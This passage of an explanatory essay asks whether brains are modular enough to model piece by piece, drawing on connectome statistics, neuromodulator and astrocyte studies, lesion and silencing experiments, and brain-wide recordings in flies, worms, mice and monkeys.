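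That comparison assumes errors in different neurons are unrelated. Suppose a cell adds up 10,000 equal inputs, each with an independent error of 10%. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.1%. If every input is 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong, and the model may develop something like epilepsy. A brain model can therefore tolerate fairly large random errors in its neurons, but not small errors that are all in the same direction.

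### Chemicals that spread

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline change the behaviour of many neurons or synapses, often at a distance from where they are released. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit them, and that researchers can't yet track them across a whole brain. In the neurons that control the lobster's stomach, neuromodulators make the same wiring produce many different rhythms, and models that omit neuromodulators may miss such changes.

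How much a neuromodulator adds to a model depends on how evenly it spreads. If its concentration M(t) is the same throughout a region, a channel or synapse i can follow a rule such as

g_i(t) = g_i (1 + a_i M(t)),

where g_i is its normal strength and a_i is its sensitivity to the chemical. Ten neuromodulators acting on a million neurons then require ten changing variables, plus a fixed set of sensitivities. If sensitivity depends only on a neuron's type and there are 100 types, 1,000 numbers are enough. If release is patchy, the model needs a separate concentration for each patch of tissue. It would still be far from simulating every molecule, but somebody has to measure the patches.

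The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best animal for studying this question, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped all their synapses. In 2023 Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues published a draft map of its signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift from one neuron to another without a synapse. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons have receptors for it, and which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting network was much denser than the synaptic one, and some of its hubs were little-studied neurons. The map shows which neurons could signal to each other, but not how often or how strongly they do.

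Also in 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the heads of living worms one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what models based on the worm's anatomy predicted. Worms with a mutation that interferes with neuropeptide release lacked some of the signals, including signals between neurons with no direct connection. In worms without the mutation, some of these signals arrived in less than a second. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

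A few slow, shared variables won't be enough to model the worm, because some of its peptides act more like ordinary synapses, quickly and between particular cells. A model has to include each of those links. That adds little computation, since 302 neurons form only about 91,000 ordered pairs, but the links are hard to measure. The worm may also be an unusually difficult case. Seung points out that its roughly 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons may need its own model. In a mammal's brain, thousands or millions of neurons share a type, and chemicals have much further to drift. Both differences make it more plausible that averages would be enough there, but nobody has made an atlas for a mammal comparable to the worm's.

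### Astrocytes and electric fields

Astrocytes are glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and don't fire spikes. A single astrocyte in a mouse touches tens of thousands of synapses. Three studies published together in *Science* in 2025 showed that astrocytes pass on signals that researchers had credited to neurons.

In slices of mouse brain, Katheryn Lefton, Thomas Papouin and colleagues found that noradrenaline, which the brain releases during arousal, weakened synapses even when the neurons lacked receptors for it, but not when the astrocytes lacked them. The astrocytes responded to noradrenaline by releasing ATP, which turned into adenosine, and the adenosine made the synapses release less transmitter. Alex Chen and colleagues found a similar chain in young zebrafish. When swimming gets a fish nowhere, it first tries harder and then gives up for a while, and this chain helps cause it to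 give up. In fruit flies, Kevin Guttenplan and colleagues found that the insect equivalent of noradrenaline can make astrocytes respond to other transmitters that otherwise have no effect on them.

A slow shared variable looks adequate for the mouse and fish results. The relay takes seconds and affects many synapses in the same way, so a model could represent it as a delayed drop in transmitter release after noradrenaline rises. A modeller could fit that rule to recordings without knowing that astrocytes were involved, but the model would then mispredict the effect of a drug that acts on them. To account for the fly result, the model would need at least one more variable, for whether the astrocytes are responsive. The main uncertainty is how local the signals are. Small parts of an astrocyte can be active independently, and if each part adjusts only the synapses next to it, one variable per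 astrocyte won't be enough.

Neurons also influence one another through electric fields. The currents in a group of active neurons change the voltage in the surrounding fluid, which slightly shifts the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 mV, but they still synchronized the neurons' spikes with the field, especially when the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

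Half a millivolt is small next to the 2.2 to 4.5 mV of noise that London and colleagues calculated. But the noise differs from cell to cell, while a field pushes thousands of neighbouring cells at once, so the field's effect doesn't average out. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang, Dominique Durand and colleagues cut a slice of mouse hippocampus (a region important for memory) completely in two and put the halves back together. A slow wave of activity still crossed the cut, where no synapse could carry it. The wave stopped crossing when they moved the halves further apart.

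Nobody has established how much electric fields matter in an awake animal, but they would be fairly easy to add to a model. They come from currents that a compartmental model already calculates, and the fields with the clearest effects change slowly and extend over many cells. It might be enough to record one value for each small block of tissue and the direction in which each neuron lies, since a field affects a cell most when it runs along the cell's length. Point neurons have no length or direction, so a model built from them would need an extra rule for how each cell responds.

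## What do maps of the brain's wiring show?

Whether the brain divides into modules depends largely on how its neurons are connected. Researchers now have complete maps of the connections between neurons in a fly's brain, and coarser maps of the connections between brain areas in mammals. At first sight, very few of the possible connections exist in the fly's brain, while most of them exist in the mammals' brains.

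### Density depends on the unit

The first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain came from a female fruit fly. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, counted 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections, leaving out connections with fewer than five synapses. On average, a neuron receives signals from about 20 others and sends signals to about 20. The chance that a given neuron connects to any particular other neuron is 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,000.

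In the worm *C. elegans*, the chance that one neuron sends signals to another is 0.036, which is 222 times higher than in the fly. A worm neuron sends signals to only about 11 others, but the network is denser because each neuron has only 301 possible partners. The fly's low density therefore mainly reflects the size of its brain.

The figures for monkeys come from tracer injections instead. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, divided the macaque's cortex into 91 areas and injected 29 of them. The ends of axons take up the tracer and carry it back to their cell bodies, so counting the labelled cells shows which areas send signals to the injected one, and how many neurons do so. Among the 29 areas, 66% of the possible links existed.

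That doesn't mean a macaque's neurons are more interconnected than a fly's. Suppose two areas have 10,000 neurons each, and one in a million of the possible connections from the first to the second exists. That makes 100 connections, so a map of areas shows a link, though almost no pair of neurons is connected. The fly's brain has 78 anatomical regions, with about 1,600 neurons each on average. If its connections were spread evenly, every region would send over 400 connections to every other, and a map of regions would show a link between every pair.

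The density of a map of brain areas also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for links. *Effects of packetization on communication dynamics in brain networks* uses an older compilation of macaque studies, with 4,090 links between 242 regions (7% of possible links), and a mouse map, with 16,864 links between 213 regions (37%). Markov and colleagues' injections revealed 36% more links than earlier studies had reported, and the new ones tended to be sparse and to run between distant areas.

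The strength of connections between areas is a better guide than their density to whether the areas are modules. In the macaque data, the strongest links were about 100,000 times as strong as the weakest. The chance of a link fell with distance, from 99% for areas less than 10 millimetres apart to below 40% for areas at least 40 millimetres apart. Markov and colleagues estimated that only about 20% of all connections in the cortex run between areas, and that about 5% reach beyond neighbouring areas.

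An 80:20 split would be a moderate separation in Simon's building. In the row of four cubicles, an inner cubicle exchanges 20% of its heat through the wall when e = 0.25. Temperatures within each room then even out about nine times faster than the two rooms converge, compared with 200 times faster when e = 0.01. The comparison is rough, because brain signals don't behave like heat and the 80:20 split is a count of connections, not a rate. Still, a split of this size doesn't guarantee that one area's activity can be summarised before the others affect it.

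### Clusters, hubs and short paths

The fly's brain is sparsely connected, but almost all of it forms one network. Lin and colleagues found that 93% of the brain's neurons belong to a single group in which a signal could travel along the connections from any neuron to any other. The shortest route between two neurons in this group is 4.4 connections long on average and never more than 13.

Short routes between neurons would be expected by chance, so they are weak evidence that everything in the brain affects everything else. If every neuron contacts 20 others, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 four-step routes from any neuron, enough to reach each of the 128,000 neurons about once. The effect along such a route may be tiny. If each of a neuron's 20 inputs contributes 5% of its total input, a neuron four steps away contributes about six parts in a million.

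Clustering, which measures how often a neuron's partners are also connected to each other, is better evidence of structure. Lin and colleagues also measured reciprocity, and found that 14% of connections had another connection running the opposite way. They compared both measures with those of random networks that kept some features of the real one.

| What the random network keeps | Clustering in the fly, relative to it | Reciprocity in the fly, relative to it |
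|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 144 times | 858 times |
| Each neuron's number of partners | 7.6 times | 44 times |
| Effect of distance on connection | 10.9 times | 46 times |
| Connections within and between the 78 regions | 2.9 times | 7.2 times |

The comparison depends heavily on which random network is used. Much of the fly's clustering arises because some neurons have many partners and because regions differ in how strongly they connect. The rest, nearly three times what those features would produce, shows that some groups of neurons are also tightly connected within or across regions. These groups can share neurons, so they aren't necessarily separate.

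The regions of the fly's brain are heavily interconnected. Only 52% of connection strength, measured by synapses, is within a region. The share is highest in parts of the central complex, which handles navigation, while the mushroom body, a centre for learning, connects mostly with other regions.

Hubs, which are neurons with many connections, could make a brain hard to divide by linking all its modules together. About 30% of the fly's neurons have more than 37 connections, and these connect to one another 5.4 times as often as average. Some of this excess is unavoidable, because neurons with many connections are more likely to connect to each other by chance. The rest also appears in a random network that has the same number of connections within and between regions. The worm has only 11 hubs.

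Lin and colleagues also deleted neurons from the map of the fly's brain, from the most connected down. The main network held together until they reached neurons with about 50 connections, then split into the left and right halves of the brain. So no small set of hubs holds the fly's brain together, and a modeller can't separate its modules by treating a few neurons as special cases.

### Modules within modules

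Evidence for modules in mammals comes mainly from maps of brain areas. In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) looked for the division into modules with the highest modularity score Q in two maps of the human brain. One had 1,000 regions, with links based on scans of five people that trace nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. The other had 104 regions, with links inferred much less directly from how the regions' volumes varied together across 259 people.

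The researchers divided each network into modules, divided each module again in the same way, and compared the modularity score, Q, at every level with scores for random networks of the same size. The fibre map had more modular structure than the random networks at three levels, and the volume map at two. A worm's nervous system and a computer chip each had more at four levels. This supports Simon's picture of modules within modules. But we can infer little from a high Q about how strongly the modules affect one another.

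Rent's rule, which comes from chip design, measures how many connections leave a part as the part gets bigger. If a part contains n units, the number of connections crossing its boundary is

C = k nᵖ,

where k is a constant and p is Rent's exponent. If p is 1, a part ten times larger has ten times as many connections to the outside, so making parts larger doesn't make them any more self-contained. If p is 0, the number stays the same however large the part gets.

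Bassett and colleagues measured the exponent by repeatedly splitting each network in half, cutting as few connections as possible. They then did the same after rewiring the networks at random or to minimise the total length of the connections.

| Network | Observed p | Randomly rewired | Rewired for short connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip, 440 units | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| *C. elegans*, 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
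| Human brain, 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The margins of error are mostly between 0.04 and 0.07, so by this measure the worm is indistinguishable from its random version. The human result is clearer when the parts are boxes of neighbouring tissue instead of the best possible cuts. The human exponent is still 0.78, but the random version's is 0.93. A box with ten times as many regions therefore has about 6 times as many connections crossing its boundary, compared with about 8.4 times as many in the random network. If regions connected only to their immediate neighbours, the number of crossing connections would grow with the box's surface area, which gives an exponent of 2/3 and 4.6 times as many connections.

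The human brain's wiring thus falls between random and purely local. In a simulation spread over many processors, putting ten times as many regions on each processor would reduce the connections between processors by about 40%. That would help, but the processors would still have to exchange a lot of data. The exponent also ignores how busy each connection is, and it was measured on maps of regions, so it may not hold for single neurons. This kind of scaling is not unique to brains and chips, since *Comparing two classes of biological distribution systems using network analysis* notes that urban transport networks show it too.

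Bassett and colleagues argue that brains have evolved longer wiring than the minimum because more complex connections let them do more. If they are right, the extra wiring carries useful signals between parts, and a model that left those signals out would probably lose abilities.

### The fly "effectome"

A connectome shows which neurons could affect each other, but not how strongly. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) call a table of those strengths the effectome. They propose measuring it by stimulating some neurons with randomly varying light and recording how others respond. The connectome makes this more practical because only about 0.01% of pairs of fly neurons have a synapse, so researchers can start by assuming that effects between the other pairs are close to zero. In simulations, this assumption cut the error at least tenfold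 for the same amount of data.

Pospisil and colleagues then predicted which circuits would matter most, using synapse counts in place of the unmeasured strengths. Their model is

r(t+1) = W r(t),

where r(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t. Each entry in the table W is the number of synapses from one neuron to another, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit, and scaled to keep activity from growing without limit.

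An eigenvector of W is a pattern of activity v that changes only in size from one step to the next, so that Wv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. After t steps, the pattern has been multiplied by λᵗ. If λ is 0.9, it still has 35% of its strength after ten steps, but if λ is 0.09, it has less than 1% after two. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore last longest. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which means that activity rotates between two patterns as it fades. The temperature patterns in the four-cubicle building were also eigenvectors.

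Almost any linear model, however tangled, can be broken down into such patterns, so the test for modules is how many neurons each pattern involves. In a thoroughly tangled brain, most patterns would involve most neurons. Among the fly's top ten patterns, about 50 neurons accounted for 75% of a pattern's power on average. That number rose to about 500 for the patterns ranked 10th to 100th, and about 1,500 for those ranked 100th to 1,000th. The top ten also overlapped very little with the others. Pospisil and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain activity comes from a large collection of small circuits that work mostly independently.

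This is the best evidence from wiring that a brain can be nearly decomposable even if short routes connect all its neurons. But the parts don't match the brain's anatomical regions. Only 10% of the top 1,000 circuits were concentrated in one place, so dividing a model along regional borders would split most of the circuits. The circuits also overlap. Their memberships total about 1.4 million across some 121,000 neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about a dozen circuits. Because the eigenvalues decline slowly, with the 1,000th still a tenth as large as the first, a model that kept only a few circuits would miss much of the activity.

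A more serious problem with the linear assumption is that it allows negative activity. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other with a strength of 0.9, and both start with an activity of 1. The linear model puts both at −0.9 on the next step, then at 0.81, then at −0.73, and so on. Real neurons can't fire a negative number of spikes, so both would fall silent. The strongest circuit in the fly model consists mainly of four neurons that inhibit one another and probably compare motion seen by the two eyes. Pospisil and colleagues had to stop activity from falling below zero to simulate what the circuit might do.

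Another of their circuits seems to pick out the strongest of several visual signals and suppress the rest. A linear model can't do that, because its response to two inputs together is always the sum of its responses to each alone. For the same reason, it can't represent one circuit switching another on or off. Circuits that look independent in the linear model might therefore interact strongly in a living fly.

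Pospisil and colleagues treat the circuits as predictions to test. Using a more realistic model, they found that a table of effects is accurate only near one state of the brain, so a sleeping fly might need a different table from a flying one. Synapse counts also approximate connection strengths well only if neurons have similar electrical properties. The predictions also assume that each neuron receives its own random input, but a flash of light drives many circuits at once.

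### A map that includes the nerve cord

The 2024 map did not include the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes a single map of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains about 156,000 neurons, and 155 people spent the equivalent of 38.6 working years correcting it.

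The team estimated how much one neuron influences another by simulating a constant signal into the first and calculating the second's eventual response. Their model was linear, like Pospisil and colleagues', and weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. It did not distinguish synapses that excite from those that inhibit, so a high influence score means that a signal can reach the second neuron, but not necessarily that it makes that neuron more active.

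The neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs are usually influenced most by sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the fly's throat have the most influence on the neurons that move the throat. The throat's movements affect those sensors in turn, which creates a feedback loop. Weaker, longer connections link these loops to related parts of the body, such as the crop, where the fly stores food.

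Many of the longer connections run through the neck, in about 1,300 neurons that descend from the brain and 1,850 that ascend from the cord. The team sorted these neurons into 17 clusters by their direct connections and matched 13 of the clusters to behaviour such as walking, feeding, grooming and escape. The team inferred most of the matches from wiring, because researchers already knew the function of only 9% of these neurons. The central complex and the olfactory system, including most of the mushroom body, had little influence on the body's outputs. The team suggests that they supervise particular actions and that most behaviour can proceed without them.

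Only about 2% of the fly's neurons pass through the neck, which makes it an obvious place to divide a model. But a division there doesn't meet the condition that modules affect one another only in aggregate. The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 that control its muscles and organs, and descending neurons in the same cluster have slightly different connections. A model that replaced them with a few general commands, such as "walk" or "turn", would lose the finer control they seem to provide.

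The map is also incomplete. Only 18% of its synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, which matters for weak links. However, the numbers of synapses between types of neuron agreed well with earlier maps of other flies, so the main pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one animal or caused by the gaps.

A map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Cell* in September 2026, also lets researchers compare the sexes. Google Research's announcement, *A connectomics milestone*, calls it the largest brain map to date. In a preprint of the work, Stuart Berg and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of the male's central-brain neurons belong to types that females lack or that clearly differ between the sexes. Even males and females therefore share most of their wiring plan, so modellers should be able to reuse circuits from one fly in a model of another.

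### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Nobody has mapped every connection in a mammal's brain. The closest is a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It covers over 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with function in the same animal.

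Neurons with similar responses to the videos were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches came. This held both within and between visual areas. Some types of inhibitory neuron also targeted particular types of excitatory neuron. These preferences show that the cortex isn't wired at random, and that neurons doing related work can form a group without occupying a separate block of tissue. But they don't set firm boundaries between groups, because the neurons also connect to many others with different responses.

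A piece this small can't show how separate the brain's larger modules are, because many of the axons in it come from cells outside it. Small samples can also hide structure. In an earlier map of 111 neurons from mouse visual cortex, Lin and colleagues found that clustering was only 6% higher than in a random network in which each neuron had the same number of partners.

### Why weak links can matter

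Simplifying a brain model by deleting its weakest links can remove many real connections. When Markov and colleagues removed the pathways with fewer than ten labelled neurons per injection, the density of the macaque network fell from 66% to 53%. Other studies had already reported 37% of the removed pathways.

The weak links between rooms in Simon's building took days to have much effect, but feedback in a brain can make a weak link matter much sooner. Suppose a local circuit receives an input I from outside and feeds a fraction w of its own activity back to itself. Its activity x settles where x = I + wx, so x = I/(1 − w). If w is 0.9, the circuit amplifies the outside input tenfold. Markov and colleagues describe local circuits in the cortex as amplifying sparse signals from distant areas in a similar way.

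Weak links may also carry information that isn't available locally. The newly found pathways in the macaque mostly joined distant areas that receive inputs from different sources. In the fly, one output neuron of the mushroom body connects to a descending neuron that makes the fly back away from unpleasant things. The 2026 team expects the output neuron to respond to smells that the fly associates with safety by inhibiting the descending neuron. If so, a small pathway could control whether a much larger set of local loops becomes active.

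In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist on that team, calls it "kind of a mystery" that the fly's cognitive regions influence behaviour so much through such weak and scattered connections. To find out which weak links matter, researchers will have to stimulate or silence them in living animals.

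Leaving out the weak links would save little arithmetic in any case. Only about 5% of connections in the macaque's cortex reach beyond neighbouring areas, so most of the computation in a simulation is for local ones. The long connections are hard to simulate mainly because their signals have to travel between processors.

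## Do brain areas do separate jobs?

A wiring map doesn't show whether an area has a job of its own. So psychologists and neuroscientists have also started with mental abilities, such as seeing, speaking and reasoning, and asked whether each depends on machinery that the others don't use.

### Is reasoning modular?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of this debate in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He held that the systems for perception and understanding language are modular, but those for reasoning and forming beliefs are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor used "module" in a narrower sense than engineers do. For him the most important feature was encapsulation, meaning that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two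 lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, so the visual system apparently can't use what you have just learned.

Fodor argued that reasoning can't be encapsulated because any belief may bear on any other. Someone wondering whether a friend is at home might draw on the weather, a train strike or the date of a football match. How plausible a belief is also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. Fodor was pessimistic about studying such reasoning scientifically, because he thought science makes progress only where nature has "joints", or simple subsystems that behave in isolation roughly as they do in place. He thought higher cognition lacked such subsystems, which are close to those in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

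His pessimism doesn't quite follow from his argument. As the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out in a related debate, a system can have access to a lot of information without reading all of it. A search engine can return any of billions of pages, but it looks up each query in an index instead of reading every page. If the brain retrieves a few relevant memories at a time, a modeller might be able to treat memory, retrieval and reasoning as separate parts. The hard part would then be explaining how the brain finds the relevant memories.

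Other researchers think the mind is modular throughout, including the parts that reason. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that specialised systems solve problems such as finding food or mates faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have produced many specialised systems. Critics answer that a few general systems with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also argued, much like Simon in his story of the watchmakers, that evolution can improve a complex system only if it can change the parts separately. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that brain areas can't change size independently, because their growth is linked.

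Carruthers also loosened the definition of a module, so that modules can use some outside information and share parts with one another. In *Moderately massive modularity* he describes the mind as massively but not wholly modular. If he is right, researchers could model higher cognition one function at a time, though a function might not have its own piece of brain tissue.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson doubts that abilities match up neatly with brain areas. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he argued that evolution and development routinely put existing circuits to new uses. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, emotion, language and mathematics, and found that a typical area of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 kinds. Broca's area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to producing speech, also helps people recognise actions and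 imagine movements.

A brain area that many abilities use could still be a module, because it could perform one operation that they all need, much as many programs call the same subroutine. A modeller could then build a model of each area once. But each model would have to work in every combination with the others, and no single one would correspond to an ability such as language or planning.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further in *The Entangled Brain* (2022), arguing that what an area does depends on which other areas it is interacting with, and that areas form overlapping networks that change from moment to moment. On this view, a model of one area in isolation wouldn't reproduce what the area does in a brain. Anyone modelling higher cognition would have to simulate large networks of areas together, including those that textbooks assign to emotion.

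### Abilities that brain damage separates

Damage to a small part of the brain sometimes removes one ability, such as recognising faces or seeing motion, and leaves the others largely intact. A single case like this is weak evidence for a module, because the lost ability may just be the most demanding one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another shows the reverse.

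In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, a patient with epilepsy. Afterwards he could repeat a short list of digits normally, but he forgot new events within minutes. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described another patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned new things normally over longer periods. One task being harder than the other can't explain both patients, so holding digits in mind and forming lasting memories must depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

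Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has provided some of the clearest evidence that brain areas for higher cognition do separate jobs. The position of the language areas varies between people, so averaging many people's scans blurs them together with their neighbours. In a 2011 study, she and her colleagues located the areas in each participant individually, by finding where sentences caused more activity than strings of made-up words. These areas lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They responded little or not at all when the same people did arithmetic, held information in mind or listened to music.

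In 2012 Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher found that Broca's area contains a patch that responds to language next to patches that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Some of the reuse that imaging studies report in Broca's area may therefore come from blurring the two kinds of patch together. Even in one person's scan, each point averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

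Studies of people with brain damage confirm that reasoning can survive without language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language loss who couldn't work out who did what to whom in simple sentences. They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Fedorenko and colleagues reported on 80 people with brain damage. Those with more damage to a network that is active during many kinds of difficult task had lost more fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Damage to the language network predicted problems with producing words but not lower fluid intelligence.

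So language is fairly separate, as Fodor expected, while much of reasoning seems to rely on one general network. That counts against the idea that reasoning is made up of separate systems for finding food, choosing mates and solving other such problems. It also suggests that language and general problem-solving could be modelled separately. But the evidence doesn't show how much information passes between them in a healthy person, who is constantly putting thoughts into words.

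### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that was common in early home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

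Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 transistors each stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need and another didn't. A neuroscientist who found brain cells with similar effects might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

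The chip does have modules, such as an arithmetic unit and registers that hold numbers, but the list of disabled games didn't reveal them. The experiment suggests that lesions can miss real modules and point to false ones. The methods may not fail as badly on brains, however. A stroke destroys millions of neurons, which is more like removing a whole unit of the chip, and a brain has much more redundancy than a chip, which can fail when a single transistor does.

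Double dissociations can mislead too. In 1995 David Plaut described an artificial network trained to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, while severe damage to another set mainly impaired its performance on concrete ones. The two sets did different jobs, but neither was dedicated to abstract or concrete words. Similarly, the cases of Molaison and K.F. show that memory depends on more than one mechanism, but they don't establish exactly what each mechanism does. The evidence for a language network is stronger because scans of healthy people and tests of patients support the same division.

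### Signals across a mouse's brain

Most older recordings covered one or two areas that researchers chose because they expected to find something there. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, instead sampled nearly the whole brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes too faintly to see, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received a drop of water for a correct choice, or a burst of noise and a short wait for a mistake.

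The team inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 "units", many of which mix the spikes of several neurons. Only 75,708 were well-isolated single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 areas.

Signals about the stimulus were the least widespread. In the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared, only 0.5% of neurons fired differently depending on whether it was on the left or the right, after the team allowed for the mouse's choice and expectations. Even in the visual cortex the share was at most about 10%, though many probes probably missed the neurons that respond to the part of the screen where the stimulus appeared. The signal reached the visual part of the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42. It appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds.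 The team detected the signal in 104 areas when they used a more sensitive test that pooled all the neurons recorded in each area.

Choice signals were more widespread. In the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it. These signals were often stronger in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum than in the cortex, the focus of most research on decisions.

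Signals about reward and movement were nearly everywhere. The researchers could tell from almost any area whether the mouse had just received water, and could estimate the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas. The reward signal may largely reflect licking, because in many areas it rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the tongue.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems handles a given behaviour. They are right that the signals are widespread, but recordings alone can't show that all those systems contribute to the behaviour. Areas that share a signal may also use it differently. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice making decisions and found that movement signals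 differed from area to area and were stronger in areas closer to the muscles.

The brain-wide recordings also contain evidence of specialisation. Fusi and Paninski, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used them to study whether cortical neurons fall into distinct groups according to what they respond to. The neurons do form such groups across the cortex as a whole, and the grouping follows the wiring between areas. Distinct groups are rare within a single area, except in the areas that first receive sensory signals. A modeller may therefore be able to treat areas as different from one another, but can't expect to divide most of them further by function.

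### Silencing an area

An area can carry a signal without being needed for the task. The brain sends copies of its movement commands to sensory areas, which can use them to discount sensations that the animal causes itself. Moving also changes what the animal feels and sees, and makes it more alert. These effects would all create movement signals in areas that don't help to choose or produce the movement. To find out whether a task needs an area, researchers have to silence the area and see what changes.

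In 2016 Leor Katz, Alexander Huk and colleagues used a drug to silence brain areas in monkeys that had learned to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in LIP, an area of the parietal lobe, gradually fire more as a monkey makes such a judgement, and many researchers had taken this as a sign that LIP makes the decision. The monkeys judged the dots about as well as before when the team silenced LIP, but did much worse when it silenced MT, an area that responds to visual motion.

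Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021, with mice that turned a wheel in response to visual patterns, much as in the brain-wide study. Movement signals appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex. The researchers then used light to silence one small site after another. Silencing changed the mice's choices only at sites in the visual cortex and in a frontal area involved in planning movements, and the effect was larger where the stimulus signal was stronger. In that task, most of the widespread cortical activity had no detectable effect on the choice.

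These results favour separation over entanglement, but silencing an area can mislead in both directions. An area may seem unnecessary because another can take over. In 2016 Nuo Li, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues briefly silenced a frontal planning area on one side of a mouse's brain. The activity that prepared the next movement soon recovered, with information from the matching area on the other side. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover. The two sides behaved like partly independent modules, each with a copy of the same plan.

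An area may also seem necessary when it isn't, because suddenly silencing it disturbs the areas it connects to. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that briefly switching off a rat's motor cortex disrupted a movement the rat had mastered. When they removed the motor cortex instead, rats could still perform the same movement after recovering from surgery.

A functional replacement for a mouse doing the wheel task could probably leave out many of the widespread signals, but an emulation would have to include them, because a signal that doesn't affect a well-practised choice may matter for learning or for another task.

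### How many dimensions does brain activity have?

A recording of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers at each moment, but far fewer may be enough to describe their activity. If two neurons always fire at the same rate, one number covers both. The dimensionality of the activity is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe it. Researchers usually estimate this with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across neurons that accounts for the most variance in their activity, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

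During simple tasks, a few patterns often account for most of the variation in neural activity. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* reports that two to four patterns explained 90% of the variance in each of three cortical areas while monkeys performed a single movement task. Explaining as much variance across all the tasks together took about five patterns in the primary motor cortex, about five in the area that senses touch, and about eight in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. The tasks seem to share most of their patterns in the motor cortex, which is consistent with *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) found that recordings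 of tens of neurons were enough to identify the main shared patterns in monkey visual cortex.

If the whole brain were like this, a few variables could replace thousands of neurons. But an animal that repeats one simple movement can't show many patterns of activity, even if its brain could produce them. More patterns appeared in the premotor cortex as the monkeys did more tasks, so the total over a lifetime could be much larger.

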